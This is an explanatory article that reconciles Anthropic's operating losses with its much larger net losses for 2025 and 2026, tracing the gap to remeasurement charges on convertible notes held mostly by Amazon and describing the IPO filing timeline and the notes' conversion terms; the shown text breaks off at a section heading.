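# The $34 billion convertible-financing charge in Anthropic's 2025 net loss

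## The leaked prospectus and the terms needed to read its two losses

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, had an operating loss of about $8 billion and a net loss of about $42 billion in 2025. The operating loss is revenue minus the costs of running the business, while the net loss also includes every other gain and charge. A single accounting charge of roughly $34 billion makes up nearly all of the difference. Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, broke the story for Reuters and explained the charge as a rise in the estimated value of financing that could eventually turn into Anthropic shares. Because the charge reflects a higher estimate of an existing obligation, Anthropic did not spend the $34 billion.

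The figures came from a draft prospectus that Anthropic had not published. The company filed a public version four weeks later and then amended it, so it helps to know which version a number comes from.

### How the documents came out

To sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), a company registers the sale with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, risks and finances. SEC staff read the form and send comments, and the company revises it.

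The early rounds of this review can happen in private. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) opened nonpublic review to all companies. The main condition is that the company must confirm it will publicly file the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show, the round of presentations to prospective investors. Until then the SEC keeps the drafts confidential, within the limits of freedom-of-information law, which exempts confidential financial information. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements* points out that if the company abandons the offering, the drafts and the correspondence about them can stay private.

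The 15-day condition is still in place. In March 2025 the SEC expanded nonpublic review for other kinds of offering but did not change the IPO procedure, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025). In May 2026 Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026) still listed shortening or abolishing the wait among suggestions for reform.

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 (Anthropic, 2026). The notice was a few sentences long and gave no price, share count or financial results. For almost five months after that, people outside the process had to rely on leaks for information about the accounts.

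| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the public read the document? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a draft Form S-1 to the SEC | No |
| 28 September | Reuters reports the 2025 losses from a draft | No |
| By 21 October | Reuters reports the net loss for the first half of 2026 from a draft | No |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its Form S-1 publicly | Yes |
| 2 November | Amendment No. 1, with third-quarter results | Yes |
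| 10 November | Anthropic sets a price range | Yes |
| 17 November | Amendment No. 3, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 | Yes |
| 18 November | The SEC declares the registration effective; Anthropic sets the price at $83 | Yes |
| 19 November | Trading begins on the Nasdaq exchange | Yes |

The second leak came in October. Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) put the net loss for January to June at $80.7 billion and again pointed to the rising value of financing convertible into shares. That draft must have been later than the one Anthropic first submitted on 1 June, before the half-year had ended, so "the draft prospectus" refers to more than one version.

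Anthropic's public filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October and leaves the price and number of shares blank. It also lacked full third-quarter results, and some commentators accused the company of hiding them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this unlikely. He argued that 26 days was too short to bring a quarter's statements up to the standard of an S-1, and predicted that the next amendment would include them. An amendment with the results followed within a week. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported $17.0 billion of revenue for the quarter from the amended filing.

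The price range followed on 10 November, when Anthropic told regulators that it planned to raise around $61 billion, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. That was 15 days after the public filing, the earliest date the SEC's procedure would have allowed a road show. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, above the top of the range, for a total of about $81 billion.

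### What a leaked draft is worth

Between 28 September and 26 October, readers could not check the $42 billion loss for themselves. Anthropic declined to comment on the Reuters story, and other outlets repeated the figures without adding evidence. For instance, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web the morning after the Reuters story, gave the same $42 billion loss and $34 billion charge and credited them to Reuters, so both articles relied on a single sighting of the document.

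Drafts also change. Even the public versions before 18 November carried a warning on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The reported total for Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power rose from $518 billion in the September draft (Wang) to roughly $800 billion in the October filing (Mowshowitz) and $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November (Rijo). Some of the increase may reflect differences in which contracts each total counts, and some is surely due to new contracts.

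Results for a period that has already closed are much less likely to change. The October draft showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported the same figure from the public filing. This is the only direct comparison available for a leaked loss. The year 2025 had also been over for nine months when Reuters saw its draft, so the leaked 2025 figures were probably close to final. Still, one matching number is weak evidence for the others, and the filed accounts take precedence wherever the two differ.

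The SEC's condition covers the drafts Anthropic submitted as well as the finished form, so the drafts must also become public, and anyone can then compare them with the press reports. The SEC also releases its staff's comment letters and the company's replies, but no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The correspondence would include any questions the staff asked about how the company valued its convertible financing.

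### From revenue down to the net loss

An income statement covers a period, usually a quarter or a year. It starts with revenue, which is what customers paid or owe for that period's services, and subtracts expenses from it. The leaked draft put 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion.

Anthropic's costs of running the business, which include computing, salaries, research, marketing and offices, came to $12.65 billion in 2025. Computing and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of that. Subtracting the total from revenue gives an operating loss of about $8 billion. The operating result shows whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them and building the next model.

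Below it, the statement lists items arising from how the company finances itself and what it owns, such as interest on loans and gains and losses on investments. These items also include any remeasurement charge, which is the expense a company records when the value of one of its liabilities rises. Tax follows, and then the net loss.

The first half of 2026 is a good worked example because Nolan took the figures from the public S-1. The costs and the "everything else" line below are calculated by subtraction from the other amounts.

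| Line of the income statement | January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion |
| Costs of running the business | −$17.0 billion |
| **Operating loss** | **−$0.7 billion** |
| Remeasurement charge on convertible notes | −$72.4 billion |
| Everything else below the operating line | −$7.6 billion |
| **Net loss** | **−$80.7 billion** |

Nine-tenths of the net loss comes from one line item unrelated to selling or running Claude. Operating loss and net loss can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's operating loss narrowed to $693 million from $2.1 billion in the same half of 2025, while its net loss became one of the largest ever recorded by a company for a half-year. Both changes are compatible with a business that was doing well. Investors thought the shares were worth more, which made Anthropic's promise to hand over shares more expensive.

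### The terms

The charge arises from convertible financing, which is something between a *liability* and *equity*. A liability is an obligation to someone outside the company, such as a debt to a lender or an unpaid electricity bill. Equity is what remains for the shareholders, who own the company, after subtracting all its liabilities from everything it has. Similarly, a family with a $300,000 house and a $200,000 mortgage has $100,000 of equity in the house.

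A *convertible note* is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms instead of being repaid. For example, someone might lend a friend $1,000 to open a bakery, with the right to take a tenth of the bakery instead of the money. If the bakery fails, the lender can at least ask for the $1,000. If it becomes a national chain, the lender would take the tenth, which would be worth far more. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes from 2023 to 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, which took the figure from Amazon's quarterly report. Press reports also call the notes convertible bonds, or simply financing.

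Under a *SAFE*, short for simple agreement for future equity, the investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company next raises money or lists on an exchange. For example, a regular customer might give the baker $500 today for shares to be issued later, at whatever price the first serious investor agrees to pay. A SAFE is not a loan, and it normally has no interest or repayment date.

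Both forms can create a *derivative liability*, an obligation whose size depends on another price, in this case the company's own share price. If a man promises his sister an ounce of gold next Christmas, he always owes her one ounce, but the cost of keeping the promise rises and falls with the gold price. Anthropic's position is much the same, with its shares in place of the gold.

To record such a promise in its accounts, a company has to value it on a particular date. *Fair value* is the price at which an asset or liability could change hands between willing parties on the reporting date. The fair value of a used car, for example, is what a buyer would pay for it now, regardless of what its owner paid. Buyers can compare plenty of similar car sales, but Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November 2026. The 2025 fair value of anything convertible into its shares was therefore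 an estimate, which is why Wang wrote of an "estimated value".

The remeasurement charge follows from putting these together. If gold rises from $3,000 to $4,000 an ounce over the year, the man who promised an ounce is $1,000 worse off, and an honest account of his finances would show that as a loss even though he has not paid anyone. He may already own an ounce, in which case he can hand it over without buying one at the higher price. There is a real dispute over whether a company's own shares are like gold it has to buy or gold it already owns.

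That makes his loss a *non-cash charge*, an expense that a company records without paying out money in that period. The most familiar example is wear and tear. If a bakery's delivery van loses $5,000 of its value in a year, the bakery records a $5,000 expense, although it paid for the van long ago. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same six months in which it recorded its $80.7 billion net loss, according to Nolan. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion of it on hand. That would be impossible if it had paid out the charges for 2025 and the first half of 2026, which together exceed $100 billion.

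A non-cash expense is not always below the operating line. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash, but this expense is a cost of running the business and so is included in the operating loss. When Anthropic leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, its $693 million operating loss for the half-year becomes an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, so those two items must have come to about $2.3 billion.

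Careful readers of the same filings can therefore disagree about whether the company makes money. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic "is profitable", citing its cash flow. Writing for the Associated Press, Ortutay (2026) called it unprofitable, "at least under standard accounting rules", in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Ortutay's wording is safer because, even excluding the entire remeasurement charge, Anthropic had an operating loss in the first half of 2026 and a far bigger one in 2025.

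## Reconciling the $42 billion net loss with the $8 billion operating loss

Reconciling Anthropic's 2025 operating loss with its net loss means listing the few items that separate them and checking that they add up to the difference. Most amounts in the table below come from the leaked draft, as Dina relayed them. The revenue figure comes from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, which drew on the public filing.

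| 2025 | $ billion | Origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.585 | Public filing |
| Computing and infrastructure | −7.33 | Leaked draft |
| Other costs of running the business | −5.32 | By subtraction |
| **Operating loss** | **−8.06** | Leaked draft |
| The charge | about −34 | Leaked draft |
| Everything else below the operating line | about 0 | By subtraction |
| **Net loss** | **about −42** | Leaked draft |

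The "everything else" line includes interest, tax and investment gains, which are unlikely to total exactly zero. The zero comes partly from rounding. A charge of "about $34 billion" could be anything from $33.5 billion to $34.5 billion, and a net loss of almost $42 billion could be as low as $41.5 billion. The other items could therefore range from a net gain of $1.1 billion to a net cost of $0.4 billion, both small compared with the charge.

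### Testing the leaked 2025 figures against the filed ones

The filed revenue of $4.585 billion is consistent with the leaked accounts. Subtracting $12.65 billion of operating costs from it gives a loss of $8.065 billion, which matches the leaked $8.06 billion loss to within rounding.

The computing bill allows a harder test. For the first nine months of 2025, Sacra gives revenue of $2.545 billion and computing costs of $4.381 billion. Taking those from the full-year amounts leaves the fourth quarter with revenue of $2.04 billion and, if the leaked $7.33 billion is right, computing costs of $2.95 billion. Revenue was then 0.69 times computing costs. Anthropic publishes this same ratio in its prospectus under the name "compute efficiency", and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives it as 0.69 for that quarter. (Tully also writes of 67 cents of sales per dollar of computing,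 which does not quite match. It would put the year's bill at $7.43 billion.)

The draft and the public filing agree on revenue and, very probably, on computing costs. The charge and the net loss are harder to check this way because only round numbers for them have circulated. But on 21 August 2026, well before Reuters saw its draft, The Inquirer (2026), a Philadelphia newspaper, carried a report that Anthropic had lost almost $42 billion in 2025, roughly five times as much as the year before. Five weeks later, Reuters added the size of the charge. That figure also fits the others, since subtracting the $8.06 billion operating loss from the $42 billion net loss leaves $33.94 billion to account for.

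### The same table for other periods

The figures for 2026 are more exact. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) replaced the half-year accounts with nine-month ones, so the third quarter can be separated from the first half. The next table gives all amounts in billions of dollars, and its 2026 columns sum correctly to the nearest million.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 | Jan–Sep 2026 |
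| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | about 0.4 | 4.585 | 16.286 | 16.956 | 33.242 |
| Costs of running the business | about −3.4 | −12.65 | −16.979 | −17.523 | −34.502 |
| *of which computing and infrastructure* | *about −2.4* | *−7.33* | *−8.945* | *−9.863* | *−18.808* |
| **Operating loss** | **−2.98** | **−8.06** | **−0.693** | **−0.567** | **−1.260** |
| Remeasurement charge | −5.3, with the line below | about −34 | −72.388 | −21.936 | −94.324 |
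| Everything else below the operating line | see above | about 0 | −7.667 | −0.788 | −8.455 |
| **Net loss** | **−8.3** | **about −42** | **−80.748** | **−23.291** | **−104.039** |

Rijo took the first-half revenue and losses from the filing, and Sacra reports the third-quarter and nine-month amounts. Subtracting Sacra's third-quarter charge of $21.936 billion from its nine-month charge of $94.324 billion gives a first-half charge of $72.388 billion, which matches the $72.4 billion that Nolan reported a week before the amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the same third-quarter net loss as Sacra. All the 2026 figures are unaudited, whereas SEC rules require auditors to sign off on the annual accounts in a prospectus.

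The 2024 column is the roughest. Its revenue and cost figures are calculated from Dina's statements that 2025 revenue was 12 times the 2024 level and computing costs were three times. The Next Web's *Anthropic is targeting an IPO the size of the largest ever* puts the 2024 net loss at $8.3 billion. The operating loss was $2.98 billion, which leaves $5.3 billion of losses below the operating line. Amazon already held convertible notes by then, so a smaller charge of the same kind as 2025's probably accounts for much of the $5.3 billion, but The Next Web gives no breakdown.

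Anthropic spent more on running the business in the third quarter than in the previous six months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company returned to an operating loss after a profitable second quarter. In the amended filing, as Rijo quotes it, Anthropic blamed $5.0 billion of computing that it had rented at short notice, at well above the price of its long-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations.

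Anthropic would presumably have needed much of that computing at any price, so only the premium over the long-term price was avoidable. The donation charge, by contrast, used no cash in the quarter and is more than three times the operating loss.

### The $7.7 billion left over

In the first half of 2026, the operating loss and the charge leave a remainder of $7.667 billion, nearly as much as the operating loss for all of 2025.

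Sacra does not break this remainder down, and Nolan's figures do not identify it either. Its size and timing do make some explanations unlikely.

Ordinary interest is unlikely to explain the remainder. At 10% a year, a company would have to owe about $153 billion for the whole six months to incur $7.7 billion of interest, and Amazon had put $8 billion into the notes. Interest also builds up steadily, while the remainder fell from $7.7 billion in the first half to less than $0.8 billion in the third quarter. Income tax is also an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic had an operating loss. Anthropic was presumably earning interest on its large cash holdings, which would have reduced the remainder, so the underlying costs may have been higher than $7.7 billion.

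A one-off cost related to raising money fits the timing better. Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round in February and announced another of $65 billion in May, and had no round of that size in the third quarter. Companies sometimes record a loss when they issue or settle financing on terms worth more to the investor than the cash exchanged. This explanation is a guess based on the timing, and nothing in the published figures confirms it.

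The remainder could also contain revaluations of instruments other than the notes, such as derivative liabilities. That depends on what the $72.4 billion already covers, which the sources describe differently. Nolan and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings, attribute the charge to convertible notes alone. Sacra describes its third-quarter figure as covering convertible notes, derivative liabilities and other financing instruments. Sacra's and Nolan's amounts agree once the third quarter is taken out, so they must be describing the same line of the income statement, and one of the descriptions is imprecise. If Sacra's is accurate, the derivative liabilities are already in the charge and cannot also explain the $7.7 billion.

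The uncertainty matters less for 2025, when the remainder was near zero and the operating loss plus the charge almost exactly equaled Anthropic's net loss. The same calculation is off by more than 9% for the first half of 2026, so it is not a reliable formula.

### How the cash flow statement adds the charge back

The cash flow statement shows the money that came in and went out. Most American companies start it with the net loss, add back each expense that used no cash, and then adjust for timing, such as bills received but not yet paid. A bakery that records a $3,000 loss after deducting $5,000 for wear on its van has taken in $2,000 more than it paid out.

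The first half of 2026 is the best period for following the steps with Anthropic's own numbers. Tully gives cash from operations of $3.93 billion and adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion. The third line below follows from these two figures.

| January to June 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Net loss | −80.75 |
| Add back: the remeasurement charge | +72.39 |
| Add back: share-based pay and non-cash donations | +2.31 |
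| All other adjustments, by subtraction | +9.98 |
| **Cash from operations** | **+3.93** |

This calculation includes the charge in the net loss and then adds it back, so the two entries cancel. If the value of the notes had not changed during the half-year, the net loss would have been $72.4 billion smaller, there would have been no add-back, and cash from operations would still have been $3.93 billion.

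The "all other adjustments" line suggests that most of the unexplained $7.7 billion was probably non-cash too. If Anthropic had paid all of it in cash as part of its operations, depreciation (the wear-and-tear expense on equipment) and timing differences would have had to account for the whole $9.98 billion, or about 61% of the half-year's revenue. If none of it was an operating cash payment, they only had to account for $2.3 billion, which is far more plausible for a company of this size.

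Adding back the charge reduces Anthropic's 2025 net loss from about $42 billion to about $8 billion, before any other adjustment. Operations used less cash than that, at least for most of the year. Nolan reports an outflow of $1.5 billion for the first half of 2025, and Sacra reports $2 billion for the first nine months. The fourth quarter may well have added to the outflow, because computing costs alone exceeded revenue by about $0.9 billion. But even if Anthropic had paid its entire operating loss in cash, the outflow would have been $8 billion, less than a fifth of the net loss.

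### Comparing the net loss with the money in the bank

Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments. It would have needed more than $62 billion from its opening balance and new funding combined to lose $42 billion in cash during the year and still have that much left.

The $42 billion cannot be money spent, because Anthropic had never raised that much by the end of 2025. Sacra puts its total funding at about $125 billion by autumn 2026, of which $95 billion came from the February and May 2026 rounds. That leaves about $30 billion from its founding in 2021 to the end of 2025. Mowshowitz's higher total of $141 billion would leave $46 billion, which is still not enough. This check is crude, but it needs no accounting knowledge.

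The same calculation works even better for the first half of 2026, when the net loss was nearly twice as large. The opening balance of $20.28 billion, plus $95 billion from the two funding rounds and $3.93 billion from operations, minus the $482 million that Tully reports for capital spending (purchases of equipment and other long-lived assets), comes to $118.7 billion. That is within about $3 billion of the $122 billion that Tully reports for Anthropic's cash and short-term investments after the May round, even though the calculation leaves out the $80.7 billion net loss. If the $72.4 billion charge had been a cash payment, the balance would have been closer to $50 billion.

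### The operating loss shrank while the net loss grew

Anthropic's operating loss fell from $8.06 billion in 2025 to $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while its net loss rose from $42 billion to $104 billion. Because the 2026 period is three months shorter, the comparison slightly exaggerates the improvement in the operating loss and makes the growth in the net loss more striking.

The operating result improved suddenly. Nolan puts the operating loss for the first half of 2025 at $2.1 billion, so about $6 billion of that year's loss must have come in the second half. In 2026, Anthropic lost about $1.67 billion on operations in the first quarter, made $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third. Total costs were growing fast, but revenue grew faster, so operating spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.76 in 2025 to $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026.

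Over the same period the charge rose from about $34 billion to $94.3 billion. It rose because the notes gained value, which the prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, attributes to "increases in our enterprise valuation". Items below the operating line made up 64% of the net loss in 2024, 81% in 2025 and 99% in the first nine months of 2026, by which point the net loss gave almost no information about whether Anthropic's revenue covered its costs.

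The net loss could be a misleading guide to the business. In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit back to an operating loss, yet its net loss was $23.3 billion, well below the first half's average of $40.4 billion a quarter.

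## The notes behind the charge: holder, terms and conversion

The charge comes from one line of Anthropic's income statement, which covers three kinds of financing. *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, an article by 董 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the line's name in Chinese, which translates back into English as "change in fair value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities and SAFEs". The amount on that line for the first half of 2026 is $72.4 billion, the same figure Nolan reported.

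The original English may differ by a word or two, but Sacra also describes the line as including derivative liabilities, so the two accounts support each other.

The line item's name does not show how much each kind of financing contributed. An income statement uses one set of labels for several periods, so each label has to cover everything on its line in any of them. If Anthropic's last SAFE had turned into shares in 2024, the word "SAFE" would still appear beside the 2026 figure. 董 reports that the convertible notes were Anthropic's only debt by mid-2026. Of the three kinds of financing, they are the only one whose history outsiders can trace in any detail.

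### Who held notes in 2025

Amazon held every Anthropic note outstanding on 30 September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That date is nine months after the 2025 accounts end, so another investor could have held notes during 2025 and converted them by then.

Google is the obvious candidate, because it also both funds Anthropic and sells it computing power. 董 cites a New York Times report, based on court documents, that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic's equity in early 2025. A company records no charge when shares it has already issued become more valuable, so a stake of that kind would not have contributed to the charge. Google may have held some notes as well, but the bulk of its position was in shares. It still was at the listing, when Google owned 13.4% of the company, including $10 billion of shares it bought that day. (董 also repeats an analyst's estimate that Google's stake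 had fallen to 5.6%, which the final prospectus shows was much too low.)

Several other agreements for Anthropic notes are too recent to have affected the 2025 loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1. The largest, with the chip company Broadcom, is for up to $42 billion and took effect on 31 March 2026. Under it, Anthropic pays chip rent in notes instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which is added to the debt. Google's note purchase agreement also dates from 2026. Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in the filed contracts, so outsiders cannot value all of them.

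Amazon's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) describes a facility, arranged in April 2026, of up to $20 billion that Anthropic could draw on by issuing new convertible notes or, after a listing, common stock. None of the money was available at the start, and it becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic seems not to have used the facility before the listing, since the $8 billion of older notes and $10 billion of preferred stock account for all $18 billion that Amazon had invested by November.

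The notes Amazon held were almost certainly the main item Anthropic revalued for 2025, possibly with smaller amounts for SAFEs, derivative liabilities or notes held by others.

### How Amazon built up $8 billion of notes

Amazon committed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Kando, a database of financial transactions, records an initial investment of $1.25 billion. Amazon's annual report for 2025 (Amazon, 2026) gives the later instalments and the quarters in which some notes converted to nonvoting preferred stock. Holders of preferred stock are usually paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or closed down.

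| Period | Notes Amazon bought | Conversion into preferred stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 to December 2024 | $5.3 billion | None reported |
| January to March 2025 | – | Some notes |
| April to June 2025 | $1.3 billion | – |
| July to September 2025 | – | Some notes |
| October to December 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| January to March 2026 | – | Some notes |
| **Total** | **$8.0 billion** | **About $1.8 billion** |

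The $1.8 billion is the difference between what Amazon invested and the $6.2 billion of principal (the amount lent) that remained in autumn 2026. Amazon's accounts imply that slightly more, $2.1 billion, had converted, because subtracting its unrealised gain on the notes from their fair value at the end of March 2026 leaves a cost of $5.9 billion. Rounding explains at most half of the gap, and interest added to the principal might explain the rest.

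At least one of these conversions was connected to a funding round. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that its gains in the first quarter of 2026 came from Anthropic's Series G round and the conversion of some notes. The conversion in the third quarter of 2025 also coincided with a new price for Anthropic's shares, which led Amazon to raise the value of its existing preferred stock by $7.2 billion that quarter.

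The conversions affect the 2025 charge because Anthropic stops revaluing a note once it converts to stock. The notes that converted early in 2025 could have added to the charge for a few weeks or months at most, and the $1.4 billion note from the fourth quarter could have added to it for no more than three months. Only the notes that Amazon held throughout 2025 were exposed to the whole year's rise in Anthropic's value.

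### Two conversion prices

The $6.2 billion of notes left in 2026 could convert into 1,840,444,962 shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. The share count and price reflect a ten-for-one split in September 2026, which divided the price per share by ten without changing any holder's stake. Before the split, the same notes would have converted into about 184 million shares at about $33.70 each, which is the price comparable with share prices from 2025.

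No note necessarily converts at $3.37. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall*, reports two fixed conversion prices, roughly $2.09 and $5.05. Together with the total principal and the total number of shares, these are enough to work out how much of the debt belongs to each price:

| Conversion price | Principal | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.09 | about $2.2 billion | about 1,045 million |
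| $5.05 | about $4.0 billion | about 795 million |
| **Average: $3.37** | **$6.2 billion** | **1,840 million** |

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in notes altogether, and its original commitment was for up to $4 billion, so the $4.0 billion matches the amount it invested beyond that commitment. The simplest explanation is that the later notes, including the two Amazon bought in 2025, all convert at $5.05, and that the $2.09 notes are what remains of the original commitment.

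If so, Amazon paid $1.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 for a note whose conversion price was far out of date. At the end of that year, Amazon valued its notes at about seven times what they had cost. An agreement to sell someone a note later at an old price can itself be a derivative liability, which may be one reason the income-statement line includes derivative liabilities. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the liabilities could have come from something else.

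The notes that converted before the listing had an even lower conversion price. Amazon's preferred stock became about 1.64 billion common shares at the listing. Some of those came from the $10 billion of preferred stock that Amazon bought directly in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's funding round that May and June priced shares at $58.90, adjusted for the split. Even at an average of half that price, $10 billion would have bought only about 340 million shares. The other 1.3 billion or more must have come from roughly $2 billion of notes, which implies a conversion price between $1.20 and $1.60 a share.

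### Why a supplier might choose notes

Amazon's accounting notes explain how it values the investment but not why the investment takes this form. The published explanations mostly address a slightly different question, why cloud companies avoid voting shares. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* describes nonvoting preferred stock as the usual arrangement when a large cloud provider funds an AI developer. The stock gives the provider a share of the gains without control. This has historically kept such deals outside formal merger review, although competition authorities in several countries have still taken an interest.

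That reasoning extends to notes that convert into nonvoting stock. Amazon also needs votes less than an ordinary investor would, because it secured commercial benefits by contract. Fortune reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade, and that Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers.

The reasons for preferring a note to nonvoting stock have to be inferred from the terms. A note gives its holder a claim to repayment, which had some value in 2023, when Anthropic was young and had little revenue. It also lets Amazon have a financial interest in more shares than the ownership cap allows it to hold. Without the cap, Amazon's stake after the listing would be 23.6%.

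Holding notes and nonvoting shares can also keep an investor out of some parts of a prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors observes that Anthropic's lists of principal holders and related parties are based on voting securities, so its largest investor-suppliers do not appear there. It is unknown whether Amazon or Anthropic wanted this outcome.

### Votes, the cap and repayment

The notes convert into Class N common stock. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N has the same rights as the Class A shares sold to the public, except that it has no votes unless the law requires them. Class N shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon's shares are therefore worth as much to such a buyer as Class A shares, even though Amazon generally cannot vote them.

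A separate term of the notes bars Amazon from owning more than 12% of Anthropic's capitalisation. If converting all the notes would take Amazon over that limit, the excess remains debt. Amazon can waive the cap, but "Amazon has elected not to waive" it, according to the final prospectus as quoted by capefearadvisors. Google's 2026 agreement has a similar limit of 14.99%.

Any notes that never convert are due for repayment in cash at maturity.

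### Why a fixed number of shares makes the notes behave like shares

A holder who can choose between repayment and a fixed number of shares will take whichever is worth more. The next table compares the two for all $6.2 billion of notes, without applying the cap.

| Price of one Anthropic share | Value of 1,840 million shares | Repayment | Better for Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.00 | $3.7 billion | $6.2 billion | Repayment |
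| $3.37 | $6.2 billion | $6.2 billion | No difference |
| $10.00 | $18.4 billion | $6.2 billion | Shares |
| $58.90 (May 2026 funding round) | $108.4 billion | $6.2 billion | Shares |
| $83.00 (listing price) | $152.8 billion | $6.2 billion | Shares |

(With two conversion prices, Amazon would make the choice separately for each group of notes, which slightly changes the values between $2.09 and $5.05.)

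Near the top of the table, the notes resemble a loan. Their value depends mainly on whether Anthropic can repay $6.2 billion, and a small change in the share price hardly affects it. Near the bottom, the right to repayment is almost irrelevant, because the shares would have to fall about 94%, from the $83 listing price to $5.05, before Amazon had reason to prefer cash for any of the notes. Above $5.05, each extra dollar on the share price adds about $1.84 billion to the value of the notes, just as it would if Amazon already owned the shares.

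The result would be different if Anthropic had promised a fixed amount of money. On the day of the listing, seven of its suppliers bought $26.0 billion of shares at the offering price of $83. They received 313.3 million shares, but would have received 351.4 million at $74, the middle of the advertised range. Either way, they would have got $26.0 billion of stock. Amazon's notes gained $16.6 billion over the same $9 rise, by capefearadvisors' calculation, because the number of shares they convert into stayed the same.

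The number of shares Amazon receives on conversion is fixed, with one exception. The notes that remained after the listing convert at the lowest of the fixed price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price, so Amazon would receive more shares if they fell below the fixed price. This protection has no effect while the shares trade anywhere near their listing price.

Most of Amazon's notes had not converted, and Anthropic still lists them as a liability, which it continues to revalue. Mowshowitz called the notes "de facto converted", which fairly describes how their value moves. The widely quoted $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic also assumes conversion, since it includes the shares that the remaining notes could become, along with staff options and other future shares. Counting only the shares that existed after the offering gives about $1.10 trillion.

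### What converted at the listing

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, all of Amazon's preferred stock converted into Class N shares, but Anthropic issued only about 16% of the shares promised under the notes. In the table below, the first line is a difference and the last is a sum, and capefearadvisors took the other figures from the final prospectus.

| Amazon's position at the listing | Shares |
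| --- | --- |
| From preferred stock | 1,643,683,700 |
| From notes that converted | 292,768,653 |
| **Held after the listing** | **1,936,452,353** |
| Still to come from rollover notes | 1,547,676,309 |
| **Total claim** | **3,484,128,662** |

The rollover notes are the part of Amazon's notes that did not convert at the listing. At $83 a share, the notes that did convert became $24.3 billion of stock, and the shares still to be issued were worth about $128 billion.

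The 12% cap is measured against a larger total than the shares outstanding. 董 describes it as a percentage of "partly diluted" capital, which includes some shares that Anthropic has not yet issued. Amazon could therefore hold 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the 13.22 billion then outstanding, without breaching the cap. If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, its holding was exactly 12% of the partly diluted total, which must then have been about 16.1 billion shares. That is between the 13.2 billion outstanding and the 18.1 billion that would exist if every option, award and note became shares.

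The 23.6% figure for Amazon's uncapped stake is its full claim of 3.48 billion shares divided by yet another total, the 14.77 billion shares that would be outstanding if only the rollover notes converted. Press reports that give Amazon's stake as 12%, 14.6% or 23.6% can all be correct.

The amount that converted depended on the size of the offering. A week earlier, when Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares, Ehsan reported that Amazon would hold 1,920,511,218 shares after the listing and receive another 1,563,617,444 later. These add up to the same total claim as the final figures. Anthropic then enlarged the sale to 980 million shares, and about 16 million of the shares Amazon was due to receive later became shares it would hold after the listing. The larger sale probably raised the total that the cap applies to, which allowed a few more notes to convert.

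### How the rollover notes convert

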